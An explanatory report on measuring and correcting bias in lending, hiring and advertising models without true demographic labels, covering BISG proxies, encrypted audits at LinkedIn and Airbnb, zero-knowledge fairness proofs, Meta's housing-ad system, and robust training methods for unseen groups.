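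The second test compared how well another system recommended items to members of six racial groups. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn classified the bias as low. But every group scored below 80% of the system's score on its full test data. An overall average cannot be higher than every group's average, so the people in the fairness test must have differed from those in the full test data. This is probably because LinkedIn excluded everyone outside the US and residents of certain states with restrictive privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues do not name the states.

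These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. Requiring that the groups' intervals not overlap makes a disparity harder to detect. If each group's rate has a margin of error of 2 points, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 4 points, while a direct test of the difference would detect a gap of about 2.8 points. The intervals also don't account for errors in BISG, and the weighted estimator can miss much of a gap that depends on race itself. Combining three groups could hide a disparity that affects only one of them.

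Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted arithmetic by running the ranking test on invented data with known answers. Every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value. This shows that the encryption did not corrupt the calculation, but it does not test the race estimates.

### When both parties belong to one company

Secure computation usually protects parties with different interests, such as a company and its regulator, from each other. LinkedIn's two teams work for the same company, and their programs run on the same cluster and exchange files through shared storage. The company already has its members' names, locations and activity, and the original survey answers. If its executives wanted a list of members by estimated race, they could order one without breaking any encryption.

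The separation still protects against lesser failures. An engineer on the product team cannot look up a member's estimated race. A thief who copies the shared files cannot read them, because the keys exist only in memory while the test runs. No table of race estimates remains for other departments to reuse. These protections are worthwhile, but outsiders have to trust that LinkedIn follows the procedure. The arrangement would be more convincing if an independent body ran one side of the calculation, although in the EU this might conflict with Article 4a's limits on access by other parties.

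### Airbnb's outside partner

Airbnb has used Project Lighthouse since 2020 to measure whether US guests of different races succeed equally often when they try to book. An outside research partner does part of the work. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain that Airbnb measures perceived race because discrimination generally depends on how one person perceives another. They also found BISG too inaccurate for the task.

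Airbnb gives each guest a random number and sends it to the partner with the guest's first name and profile photo, in an encrypted file that only the partner can open. The partner's staff record the race they perceive, without using software to guess it, and return only the random numbers and perceived races. By then, Airbnb has deleted the link between the random numbers and the guests' accounts.

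An unusual booking history could still identify a guest, so Airbnb alters the histories until at least k guests share each combination of acceptances and rejections, a rule called k-anonymity. Basu and colleagues recommend k = 5. Each set of guests with the same combination must also include at least two perceived races. If everyone in a set has the same perceived race, Airbnb changes someone's at random.

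Basu and colleagues illustrate the blurring with five guests and k = 2.

| Guest | Accepted | Rejected | After blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | Removed |

The overall acceptance rate falls from 74% (17 of 23 requests) to 55% (6 of 11), almost entirely because the most active guest disappears. The loss is much smaller in realistic data, where many guests have identical histories. In simulations with 400,000 requests, k = 5 made a 1-point reduction in the racial gap look 3.4% smaller than it was, and k = 100 made it look 11.3% smaller. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb now scores how much information remains after the blurring, using data that excludes race.

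Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reports that guests of every perceived race succeeded in more than 90% of their booking attempts in 2021, and that the gap was widest between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white.

The partner makes it harder for Airbnb to connect race with accounts, but data can also leak from the partner. Basu and colleagues considered it likely that a malicious employee there could identify some guests by matching their photos with public ones. A malicious Airbnb employee could also alter the program to save the link between random numbers and accounts. They thought this unlikely but more damaging, because it would expose everyone in the dataset. No outsider sees LinkedIn's data, but LinkedIn has to rework each new measure to run under encryption, while Airbnb's analysts can run ordinary statistics on the blurred records.

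### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Secure hardware is a faster way to compute on hidden data. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read, and sign a statement identifying the program. A bank and an auditor could both send encrypted data to such a machine. It would decrypt the data inside the sealed area and release only each group's approval rate. The signed statement could also identify the model. However, both parties must trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken this kind of protection, as with the 2018 Foreshadow attack on Intel processors.

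A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and it requires no special hardware. A company first publishes a commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the company from changing it. The company then proves that this model meets a fairness limit. Later, it can prove to a customer that the same model made a particular decision.

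Proving fairness by proving the model's decisions on thousands of test records is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a limit on the disparity from the model's parameters and summary statistics about each group. If a model adds 3 points to an applicant's score for every $10,000 of income, and group A earns $10,000 more on average than group B, then income adds 3 points to the gap in average scores, whoever the individual applicants are. *FairZK* extends this reasoning to neural networks and reports these times:

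| What the company proves | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, from many individual decisions (earlier method) | 62,000 parameters | About 4 days (estimate) |
| Fairness, from parameters and group statistics (FairZK) | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| One output of a language model (earlier method, on graphics processors) | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes |

FairZK is a large improvement in speed, but it only proves a limit on the gap in average scores, which does not guarantee similar approval rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the average gap is only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 would approve all of group A and none of group B. The proof also depends on the group statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census figures, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population.

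FairZK also leaves the second step, proving that each decision came from the committed model, to other methods. If each proof takes 15 minutes, a company could not do this for every user of a large language model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a broader framework for zero-knowledge audits and tests it on a financial-risk example, but leaves industry trials and fairness checks on datasets to future work.

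A company can also cheat by recognising the auditor's queries. It may be able to infer each test applicant's group and adjust its answers until the approval rates match, then treat real applicants differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this harder. The company must answer a large set of queries, and the auditor collects only some of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching records without revealing which ones. The company doesn't know which answers count, so cheating becomes easier to detect after the audit. The method does not prevent cheating, but it requires no change to the model.

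### What encryption does not repair

An encrypted calculation gives the same answer as an ordinary one on the same data, so it carries over any errors from estimated race or selective response. More people may answer a survey that protects their privacy, but this protection does not correct for those who still refuse.

False inputs are harder to notice with this protocol than in an ordinary audit, where someone might look through the records and find an implausible value. A product team could submit better results than its model produced, or an applicant could enter the wrong group, and the protocol would process both without raising an error. To prevent deliberate manipulation, the company would have to prove that its inputs match what its model did for real customers.

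Small groups and repeated queries can expose individuals even if nobody breaks the encryption. If one test counts 412 people from group B among 1,000 customers, and a second test without Maria counts 411 among 999, then Maria belongs to group B. LinkedIn therefore requires a minimum number of records and forbids repeating a test with only a few entries changed.

Adding noise to the totals is a more systematic defence. With ε = 1, the standard method changes a count by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases, which is enough to hide whether Maria was included. Adding this noise to the two approval counts in the worked table could easily move the 30-point gap by 4 points, but with 10,000 people in each group it would move the gap by only 0.04 points. Measurements are therefore least accurate for small groups, whose members most need the protection.

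The privacy loss also adds up across releases, so ten releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of up to 10. This probably applies to LinkedIn's survey noise too. The company does not store the altered answers, so it presumably draws new noise for each test. Two tests at ε = 4.5 could then together change the odds about a member's race by a factor of up to e^9, or about 8,100.

Someone has to choose the categories before the calculation starts. LinkedIn uses the six in the US government's 1997 standard, which counts people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so its tests cannot detect bias against them. The government added a separate category in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues expect the choice to be harder in Europe, where the relevant distinctions, such as Roma descent, religion or migration status, vary by country.

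## Correcting a model with estimated or partial group labels

Once a lender has estimated a disparity, it can use the same estimated labels to reduce it. Correcting the disparity is riskier than measuring it, because the correction changes who gets a loan and the lender will often check the result with the same labels it used to make the correction.

### Where to intervene

A developer can change the training data, the training objective or the final decision.

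| What changes | Group information needed for training | Group information needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the weights or values of the training records | A label or estimate for every training record | None if only the weights change |
| Objective: a limit or penalty on the gap between groups | Labels or estimates for the training records | Usually none |
| Decision: a separate cut-off or adjustment for each group | Decisions, outcomes and labels for a sample | Every new applicant's group |

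A common way to change the data is to weight each record by (share of its group × share of its outcome) / share of that combination. In the worked table, group B's good borrowers get a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 1.17 and group A's get 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875. The 60 good borrowers in group B and the 80 in group A then each count as 70, so both groups repay equally often in the weighted data. If 20% of the group labels are wrong at random, the weighting only narrows the gap in repayment rates from 20 points to 13.

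### How equalising estimated groups can miss the true gap

In the two-cell example, cell H has 160 Black and 40 white applicants, and cell L has 80 Black and 720 white applicants. Suppose the lender treats everyone in H as Black and everyone in L as white. It then picks refused applicants in H at random and approves them until both cells have the same approval rate.

If the lender approved 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants everywhere, the approval rates would be 54% in H and 68% in L. Raising H's rate to 68% would take 28 more approvals there, about 24 for Black applicants and 4 for white applicants. The Black approval rate would rise to 60% (144 of 240) and the white rate to 70.5% (536 of 760), leaving a gap of 10.5 points. The table compares this case with two of the others.

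| What approval depended on | True gap before | True gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cell (H 50%, L 70%) | 12.3 | 0 |
| Only race (Black 50%, white 70%) | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Both (H: Black 50%, white 40%; L: Black 80%, white 70%) | 8.4 | −4.7 |

In the last row, the correction overshoots and the lender now favours Black applicants. Yet after the correction, both the thresholded and weighted estimators give a gap of exactly zero in all three cases.

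### Adjusting decisions with imperfect labels

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds. The adjusted model approves each applicant with a probability that depends on the original decision and the applicant's group. A linear program finds the four probabilities that equalise both error rates across groups with the fewest mistakes. The paper examines what happens when the developer calculates these probabilities from partly wrong group labels but applies them using correct ones.

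They proved that neither the true-positive gap nor the false-positive gap can grow if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, the label errors must be unrelated to the model's decision. Second, the label error rates for the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, with each below 100%.

Under these conditions, errors in the group labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the adjustment is too small. In the worked table, the true-positive rates are 80% and 60%. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the rates appear to be 77% and 65%, and the lender corrects for a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

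If the conditions don't hold, the adjusted model can be less fair than the original. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the first condition is plausible when surname predicts race and income predicts creditworthiness. That seems optimistic for BISG. It most often fails to identify Black people as Black when they live in wealthy areas, and a credit model is probably more likely to approve these people.

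The researchers tested the method on 1,885 people, predicting drug use from demographic and personality data. They estimated gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the adjustment reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false-positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false-positive gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, an increase they attribute to the small sample.

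Even a successful adjustment requires each new applicant's true group. An employer that uses voluntary forms might know it, but a credit-card company generally does not. US law also makes separate cut-offs by race risky for both.

### Constraints that hold for every plausible grouping

A developer can instead limit the gap between groups during training. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, calculated how far a model can exceed this limit when the group labels are wrong. If the labels give each group its correct share of the population but miss 40% of one group's members, a model that meets the limit on the labelled groups can exceed it by up to 40 percentage points for the true group.

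They then proposed two stricter methods. The first, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), requires the limit to hold for every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the labelled group, based on the share of labels that are wrong. The second, soft assignment, uses a small separate dataset to estimate how often people with each label belong to each true group. The limit must then hold for every way of assigning people to groups that matches those estimates. This requirement turns the bounds of Kallus and colleagues into a training rule.

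Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 48,842 US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They required the true-positive rate of each of three racial groups to be no more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate, and randomly changed some of the race labels. A model trained with the true labels had an error rate of 14.6%.

| Labels changed | Error rate, DRO | Error rate, soft assignment |
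|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% |

Both methods met the limit on average, within the margin of error. A model trained as if the wrong labels were correct stayed almost as accurate as one trained with true labels, but it exceeded the limit by more as the labels got worse.

The stricter methods give up accuracy to get their guarantee. With half the labels changed, either method is only slightly more accurate than predicting that nobody earned more than $50,000, which would be wrong for the about 24% of people in these data who did. The two-cell example suggests why. The true gap there is uncertain because 120 approvals could belong to either race. Without a better proxy, the lender can reduce that uncertainty only by approving or refusing nearly everyone in a cell, and a model that refused everyone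 would satisfy the constraint perfectly.

### Proxies built for a later correction

A proxy that often misidentifies individuals can still be good enough for correcting a model. To equalise approval rates, the lender only needs a proxy that correctly estimates how many group members each candidate model would approve. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to train such proxies.

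They mainly studied equal error rates. Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let ẑ be the proxy's estimate of z. For every model h that the developer might choose, the proxy must satisfy

E[z × 1(h is wrong)] / E[z] ≈ E[ẑ × 1(h is wrong)] / E[ẑ].

The left side is the group's true error rate, and the right side is the rate the weighted estimator gives. BISG does not guarantee that the two are equal. Suppose it gives everyone in cell H an 80% probability of being Black, but only 60% of the people there with long credit histories are Black. If a model approved only those people, the estimator would overstate how many Black applicants it approved.

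Training the proxy works like a game between two algorithms. One searches for the candidate model for which the proxy is most misleading, and the other adjusts the proxy to reduce that error. They repeat this many times, and the final proxy is an average over the rounds. Someone must hold true labels to train the proxy, but the developer who later uses it does not need them.

Diana and colleagues tested simple linear proxies on census survey data from New York State. When they predicted whether 101,270 people had high incomes, correcting for race with the proxy gave an error gap about 0.3 points larger than correcting with true labels, and an overall error rate about 1 point higher. When they corrected for age, the proxy did almost as well as true labels. These are good results, though the largest racial gap in this test was only about 2.5 points to begin with.

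On some other tasks the proxy failed and the corrected models exceeded the fairness limit, but the researchers could detect each failure while training the proxy. The guarantee assumes that the developer's data come from the same population as the proxy's training data, so a proxy trained on mortgage applicants may fail on credit-card applicants. The researchers could not have detected a later change in the population during training. They recommend proxies only when collecting the real attribute is impossible.

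### Adding a small sample of true labels

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) turns the tax-audit study's weighted and regression estimates into a training method. The method assumes that the developer has BISG probabilities for everyone and true group labels for about 1% of people.

When the two covariances described earlier have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates, and the regression estimate is the larger. The method therefore limits the regression estimate, calculated on all the data, and uses the labelled sample to reject models whose covariances have different signs. It solves the problem once with both covariances positive and once with both negative, then keeps the more accurate model.

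The two-cell example shows why the second check matters. After the lender equalised the cells, the regression estimated a gap of zero, but the true gap was 10.5 points. A labelled sample would have shown that Black applicants did worse than white applicants in the same cell and that, within each race, people in H now did better than people in L. The covariances therefore had opposite signs, so the method would have rejected the model.

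Elzayn and colleagues tested this by predicting which Florida voters would turn out in 2016. They used 150,000 records, of which 1,500 had true race labels, and set limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on each of three fairness measures. The method's average results over ten trials met all 12 limits on new data. Training on only the 1,500 labelled records with a fairness limit met none. Wang and colleagues' soft-assignment method met one, though it covered only two of the three measures.

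Using the labels alone probably failed because there were too few. Roughly 200 of the 1,500 labeled voters would have been Black, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, too wide to enforce a 4-point limit. The BISG probabilities add information from the other 118,500 people in the training data.

The combined method was sometimes less accurate than the alternatives, especially when it equalised false-positive rates. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the average of many models produced during training, but the experiment used the single best one. The method also needs a labelled sample that represents everyone else, and a sample of volunteers may not do so.

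### Are weaker proxies better?

All of these methods work better with more accurate labels, but accurate estimates also expose more about people. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) argues that organisations should deliberately use inaccurate proxies and correct for the errors mathematically.

In the worked table, the model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the rates appear to be 64% and 46%. This reduces the measured gap from 30 points to 18, which is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A lender that knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 18 by 0.6.

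The lender can estimate the error rate without any true labels if it has three proxies whose mistakes are independent. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the proxies are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first and second then agree on 62% of people, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The first proxy's shrinkage factor is √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, so its error rate is (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 20%. Zhu and colleagues use a more general version that allows for groups of unequal size and error rates that differ between groups.

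The method works poorly when the proxies' errors are not independent. If the proxies all use names, they will tend to misclassify the same people. In the extreme case, three identical proxies always agree, so the method estimates their error rates as zero and leaves the measured gap at 18 points.

One test on criminal-risk data used three name-based classifiers that averaged 69% accuracy. Using their labels directly gave estimates of approval-type gaps that were off by 41 to 51% of the true value. Correcting the estimates with one set of error rates for everyone reduced the error to between 11 and 31%. Correcting them with separate error rates for each prediction, which should be more precise, was slightly worse than no correction for two of the seven models.

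The ranking changed in a test on photographs of celebrities. With mild artificial noise, correcting with the single set of error rates raised the error in the measured gap from 7% to 21%, while correcting with separate rates lowered it to 5%. The researchers recommend separate rates if the proxies' errors are independent, but an organisation with no true labels can check this only roughly.

The correction also helped to train fairer models. When the researchers trained a model to recognise smiles, the gap between men and women was 5.8 points with noisy labels, 2.1 with true labels, and between 1.5 and 4.5 with corrected labels. But they made the "weak" proxies in this test by adding noise to a gender classifier that was right 93% of the time, so someone still had to run an accurate classifier on every face.

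Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one, which further weakens the privacy argument. If groups are of equal size and three independent proxies, each right 69% of the time, all label someone as Black, the probability that they are correct is about 92%. The correction works because the proxies are independent, but that independence also makes their combined labels more revealing.

Weak labels also require more data. If 40% are wrong, the measured gap is a fifth of the true one. Multiplying it by five to correct it also multiplies the sampling error by five, so the lender would need 25 times as many people for the same precision. Deliberate noise is more useful when an organisation adds it to true labels, as LinkedIn does with its survey answers, because it then knows the error rate and needs only one noisy label per person.

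### Newer methods

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) infers the sensitive attribute from the model's own inputs, without a census table or any labels. Generalised linear models include ordinary linear and logistic regression, which many lenders use.

The method assumes that some inputs are distributed differently in each group. It sorts people into clusters that fit this pattern and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each cluster, in much the same way as BISG:

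P(cluster k | inputs) = p(k) f(inputs | k) / Σ p(j) f(inputs | j), where the sum runs over all clusters j.

Here p(k) is the size of cluster k and f describes how its inputs vary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probabilities and updating p and f until they stop changing. It then removes the part of each input that the clusters predict and fits the model to what remains, while limiting or penalizing any link between predictions and clusters.

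Lin and Booth report that this substantially reduced group disparities in three standard datasets with a modest loss of accuracy. But nothing in the calculation ensures that the clusters correspond to race. In a lender's files, they could just as easily separate homeowners from renters. One suggested way to choose between clusterings is to take the one with the smallest gap in outcomes, which could favour clusters that have little to do with the disadvantaged group.

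Removing the clusters' influence also affects individual decisions. If incomes average $50,000 in one cluster and $40,000 in the other, an applicant earning $45,000 counts as $5,000 below average in the first and $5,000 above average in the second. If the clusters match race, the finished model treats two people with the same income differently because of their estimated race, which US credit law forbids.

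Other methods start from partial labels. Several in the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues (not the team that developed soft assignment) train a classifier on the people with labels and account for how confident its predictions are for everyone else. This avoids the worst guesses, but relying on confident estimates can have the same drawback as a high BISG cut-off, which mostly finds Black people who live in segregated areas. APOD uses active learning, in which the algorithm chooses whose labels to collect next. This makes better use of a small survey budget, provided the people chosen will answer.

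### Meta's housing adverts

Meta has used estimated race to correct a system on a much larger scale. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2019 charge by the housing department. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race and sex to decide which users saw housing adverts. The two sides settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which it introduced for US housing adverts in January 2023.

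Meta's system compares the people who have seen an advert with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting. Suppose the eligible audience is 50% women, but women account for 62% of the advert's first several hundred views. The system would then adjust the advert's value in the auctions that decide what each user sees, so that later views bring the mix closer to 50%. It repeats this throughout the campaign. For race, the system estimates each viewer's group with BISG and adds noise to the totals for differential privacy. Meta designed the adjustment to work from these noisy totals, without using the estimated race of the person about to see the advert.

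The settlement required Meta to bring the difference between the actual and eligible audiences to no more than 10% by the end of 2023. Meta had to do this for 91.7% of the covered housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which the settlement would no longer require Meta to keep the system.

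In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with real adverts. The system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people and for allowing Meta to meet the targets by levelling down.

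A system can meet the target for estimated race but miss it for true race. In the North Carolina example from the advertising audits, 50% of the people whom BISG labelled Black were Black, as were 14% of those it labelled white. If delivery depended only on true race, the difference in delivery rates between the labelled groups would be 36% of the true difference (50% − 14%). According to Elzayn and colleagues, Meta has begun asking users to volunteer demographic information, which would allow a more direct check.

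### Correct, then measure again

Whichever method a lender chooses, it should test the corrected model on people whose true group it knows:

1. Before making any correction, set aside a random sample of people with true labels. Do not use these labels to train the model, tune it or choose between candidates.
2. Correct the model with the estimated labels and any remaining true ones.
3. Run the old and new models on the sample, and compare approval rates by true group, with margins of error. Do the same for true-positive and false-positive rates if the outcomes are known.
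4. If the model fails and needs another correction, use a new sample for the next test. A lender that tries 50 models on the same sample will probably find one that looks fair by chance.

The sample has to be large enough to rule out a gap that matters. If a minority makes up 5% of a sample of 15,000, the sample includes 750 people from that group, and the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the measured gap is 1 point, the lender can reasonably claim that the true gap is below 5 points, but not that it is zero. In the EU, Article 4a requires the lender to delete the labels once the bias is corrected, so the lender should finish the test before deleting them.

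Without true labels, the lender can report that the gap between estimated groups fell and publish bounds on the true gap. Unless it can defend one of the assumptions behind the estimators, it cannot claim that the true gap shrank or that the correction did not put the other group at a disadvantage. In the two-cell example, the lender's files would look the same whether the correction left a true gap of zero or 10.5 points.

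## Finding and protecting badly served groups with no labels

Some organisations have neither group labels nor a usable proxy. For example, a lender that suspects its model disadvantages disabled applicants cannot estimate disability from names and addresses. But it can see how the model treats each applicant, so it can search for clusters of people who are treated badly, or train the model to do better on the people for whom its predictions are least accurate, whoever they are.

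### Searching for badly treated clusters

Holstege and colleagues adapted a clustering tool for audits and tried it on the risk scores of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency. An audit with the tool has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of how the model treats each person, such as whether it makes an error, and sets aside part of the data.
2. The tool starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it in two, keeping people with similar characteristics together.
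3. It keeps splitting whichever cluster varies most on the chosen measure. It accepts a split only if both halves are large enough and the average in at least one half is no lower than before.
4. The auditor assigns the people set aside to the nearest cluster and tests whether the clusters still differ.

The auditors measured the share of students whom the algorithm rated high risk rather than its errors, because DUO knew whether the algorithm was right only for the 3,179 students its staff had reviewed. In the 2014 data, the tool found three clusters.

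| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students living nearer their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The high-risk rates were almost the same among the 20% of students set aside for testing. The last column comes from the statistics office's counts, which the tool did not use. Without those counts, the auditors would have known only that the algorithm singled out vocational students who lived near their parents. They would have needed someone familiar with Dutch society to suspect a link with migration, and a lawyer to judge whether the difference was justified. Holstege and colleagues present the clusters as a starting point for such experts.

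DUO's algorithm was an easy test for the clustering tool, which grouped students by education, age and distance from their parents. These characteristics largely determined the score, so the tool was bound to find clusters with different scores. Anyone who read the rules could see that an 18-year-old living within a kilometre of their parents scored 120 at the lowest vocational level and 80 at university. A clustering tool is more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs.

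From the 2019 results, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged students with a non-European background overall. The tool found one cluster with a high-risk rate of 46% and another with 17%, and estimated that 36% of students in the first and 14% in the second had a non-European background. But the statistics office's counts showed a slightly lower high-risk rate for these students than for students of Dutch origin. Those counts included the roughly 11,000 students in the "unknown" category described earlier, whom the clustering left out.

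Clustering can also find differences that do not exist. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the model treated every cluster equally. They still found substantial differences when they tested the clusters on the data used to form them, but these disappeared on new data. Testing many clusters also causes false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The auditors used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This kept false alarms to the intended rate but made real differences harder to detect.

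A third problem arises when bias is measured by the model's own predictions. A model trained on noise will still predict slightly different outcomes for different kinds of people, and an auditor using an ordinary test will often find bias as a result. The auditor can instead shuffle the true outcomes many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. Whether a difference that arose by chance is a false finding depends on the question, since the model does treat those people differently.

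For image models, *UDIS* (2021) clusters pictures that the model represents in similar ways. This can produce hundreds of clusters, so the method ranks them by accuracy and shows developers only the few most likely to reflect bias. The developers then have to work out what the pictures in each cluster have in common.

A lender learns only whether approved applicants repay. In the worked table, it would see 6 defaults among the 70 people it approved in group A and 4 among the 40 in group B, which are similar rates. It would never learn that it had refused 16 good borrowers in group A and 24 in group B. No method in this section can detect or correct errors that are missing from the data.

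### Training on the worst fraction

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A loss of 0.1 means the model gave that outcome a 90% probability, and a loss of 1.4 means 25%.

Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 for seven people and 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for three others. The average is 0.35. The worst fifth, the two people with the highest losses, averages (0.9 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.15. No group of two or more people can have a higher average, because everyone else has a lower loss than these two. Reducing the 1.15 therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for any group that makes up at least a fifth of the data, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

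This is the simplest form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If a is the smallest share that a group could make up and ℓ is a person's loss, the average loss of the worst fraction is

worst fraction = min over η of { η + E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] / a }.

Here η is a cut-off, and only losses above it count. With a = 0.2 and η = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.05 / 0.2 = 1.15. Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Because the formula averages over individuals, a developer can minimise it with the usual training methods.

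The cap can be very loose. Suppose the protected group consists of two of the ten people, with losses of 0.1 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.3, slightly lower than the other eight people's 0.36, but the cap is still 1.15. Training on the worst fifth would then focus on two people outside the group.

Each person in the worst fifth carries half the weight, compared with a tenth in ordinary training. This is a problem if the person with the loss of 1.4 repaid their loan but a clerk recorded a default, because half the training weight then goes to fitting the clerk's error. With the correct outcome, their loss would be 0.28 and the worst fifth would average 0.70.

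### The chi-square version and the smallest group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a version that changes people's weights more gradually. Let w be a person's weight, with w = 1 for everyone in the original data. The method considers every reweighting for which the average of (w − 1)², known as the chi-square divergence, is at most (1/a − 1)². It then minimises the highest loss that any of these reweightings can produce, which equals

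min over η of { η + C √E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²] }, where C = √(1 + (1/a − 1)²).

This constant follows *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021). The 2018 paper has an extra factor of 2 inside the root, which makes the cap looser. People with losses below η again get zero weight, and those with losses above η get weight in proportion to the excess.

The limit is larger than it needs to be. With a = 0.2, it is (5 − 1)² = 16. To put all the weight on two of the ten people, the method gives each of them a weight of 5 and everyone else 0, for a divergence of (2 × 16 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 4. A limit of 1/a − 1 = 4 would be enough to cover every group that makes up at least a fifth of the people.

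| Training method | Weight on the seven losses of 0.1 | On 0.5 | On 0.9 | On 1.4 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Worst fifth | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.15 |
| Chi-square, limit of 4 | 0% | 6% | 31% | 63% | 1.19 |
| Chi-square, limit of 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.40 |

With the published limit, a single record can receive all the weight. In a large dataset, the same limit would let the method put all the weight on the worst-served 6% of people, even though the developer had assumed that every group made up at least 20%.

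The developer has to guess a. For the ten losses, the worst-fraction cap is 0.60 if a is a half and 1.40 if it is a tenth. A smaller a protects smaller groups but gives outliers more influence, and groups smaller than a have no guarantee. In practice, developers often choose the a that gives the best results. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on photographs of celebrities, the best values were far larger than the smallest group's share of the data, which was about 0.8%, so the guarantee did not cover that group.

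### How a minority leaves a service

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that companies retrain on their own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it. The next model has fewer examples of that accent and may work even worse.

In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the model's error rate for that group. The company can choose between two models. The first has a 20% error rate for both groups, so each group settles at 5,000 users, the size at which 1,000 people leave each month. The second has error rates of 10% for group A and 50% for group B, so the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users.

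When the groups are equal in size, the first model has the lower average error, 20% compared with 30%. But if group B falls below a quarter of the users, the second model does. A company that minimises average error will then switch to the second model, and group B will shrink to a sixth of the users. The second model's average error will then be 17%, so the company will keep it when it retrains. A company that minimised the error of the worse-served group would have stayed with the first model.

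Hashimoto and colleagues proved that average-loss training can be unstable even when two groups are equally large and equally well served, so that a small random change eventually makes them unequal. In their simulation with two equal groups, one group's accuracy usually began to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They also tested text autocomplete by training simple language models on 366,361 tweets, using five different shares of African-American English from 10% to 90%. For each share, they trained one model with average loss and another with DRO. They then asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to each retype ten tweets using a keyboard with one of these models. Half received tweets in African-American English and half in Standard American English. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction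 from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the keyboard.

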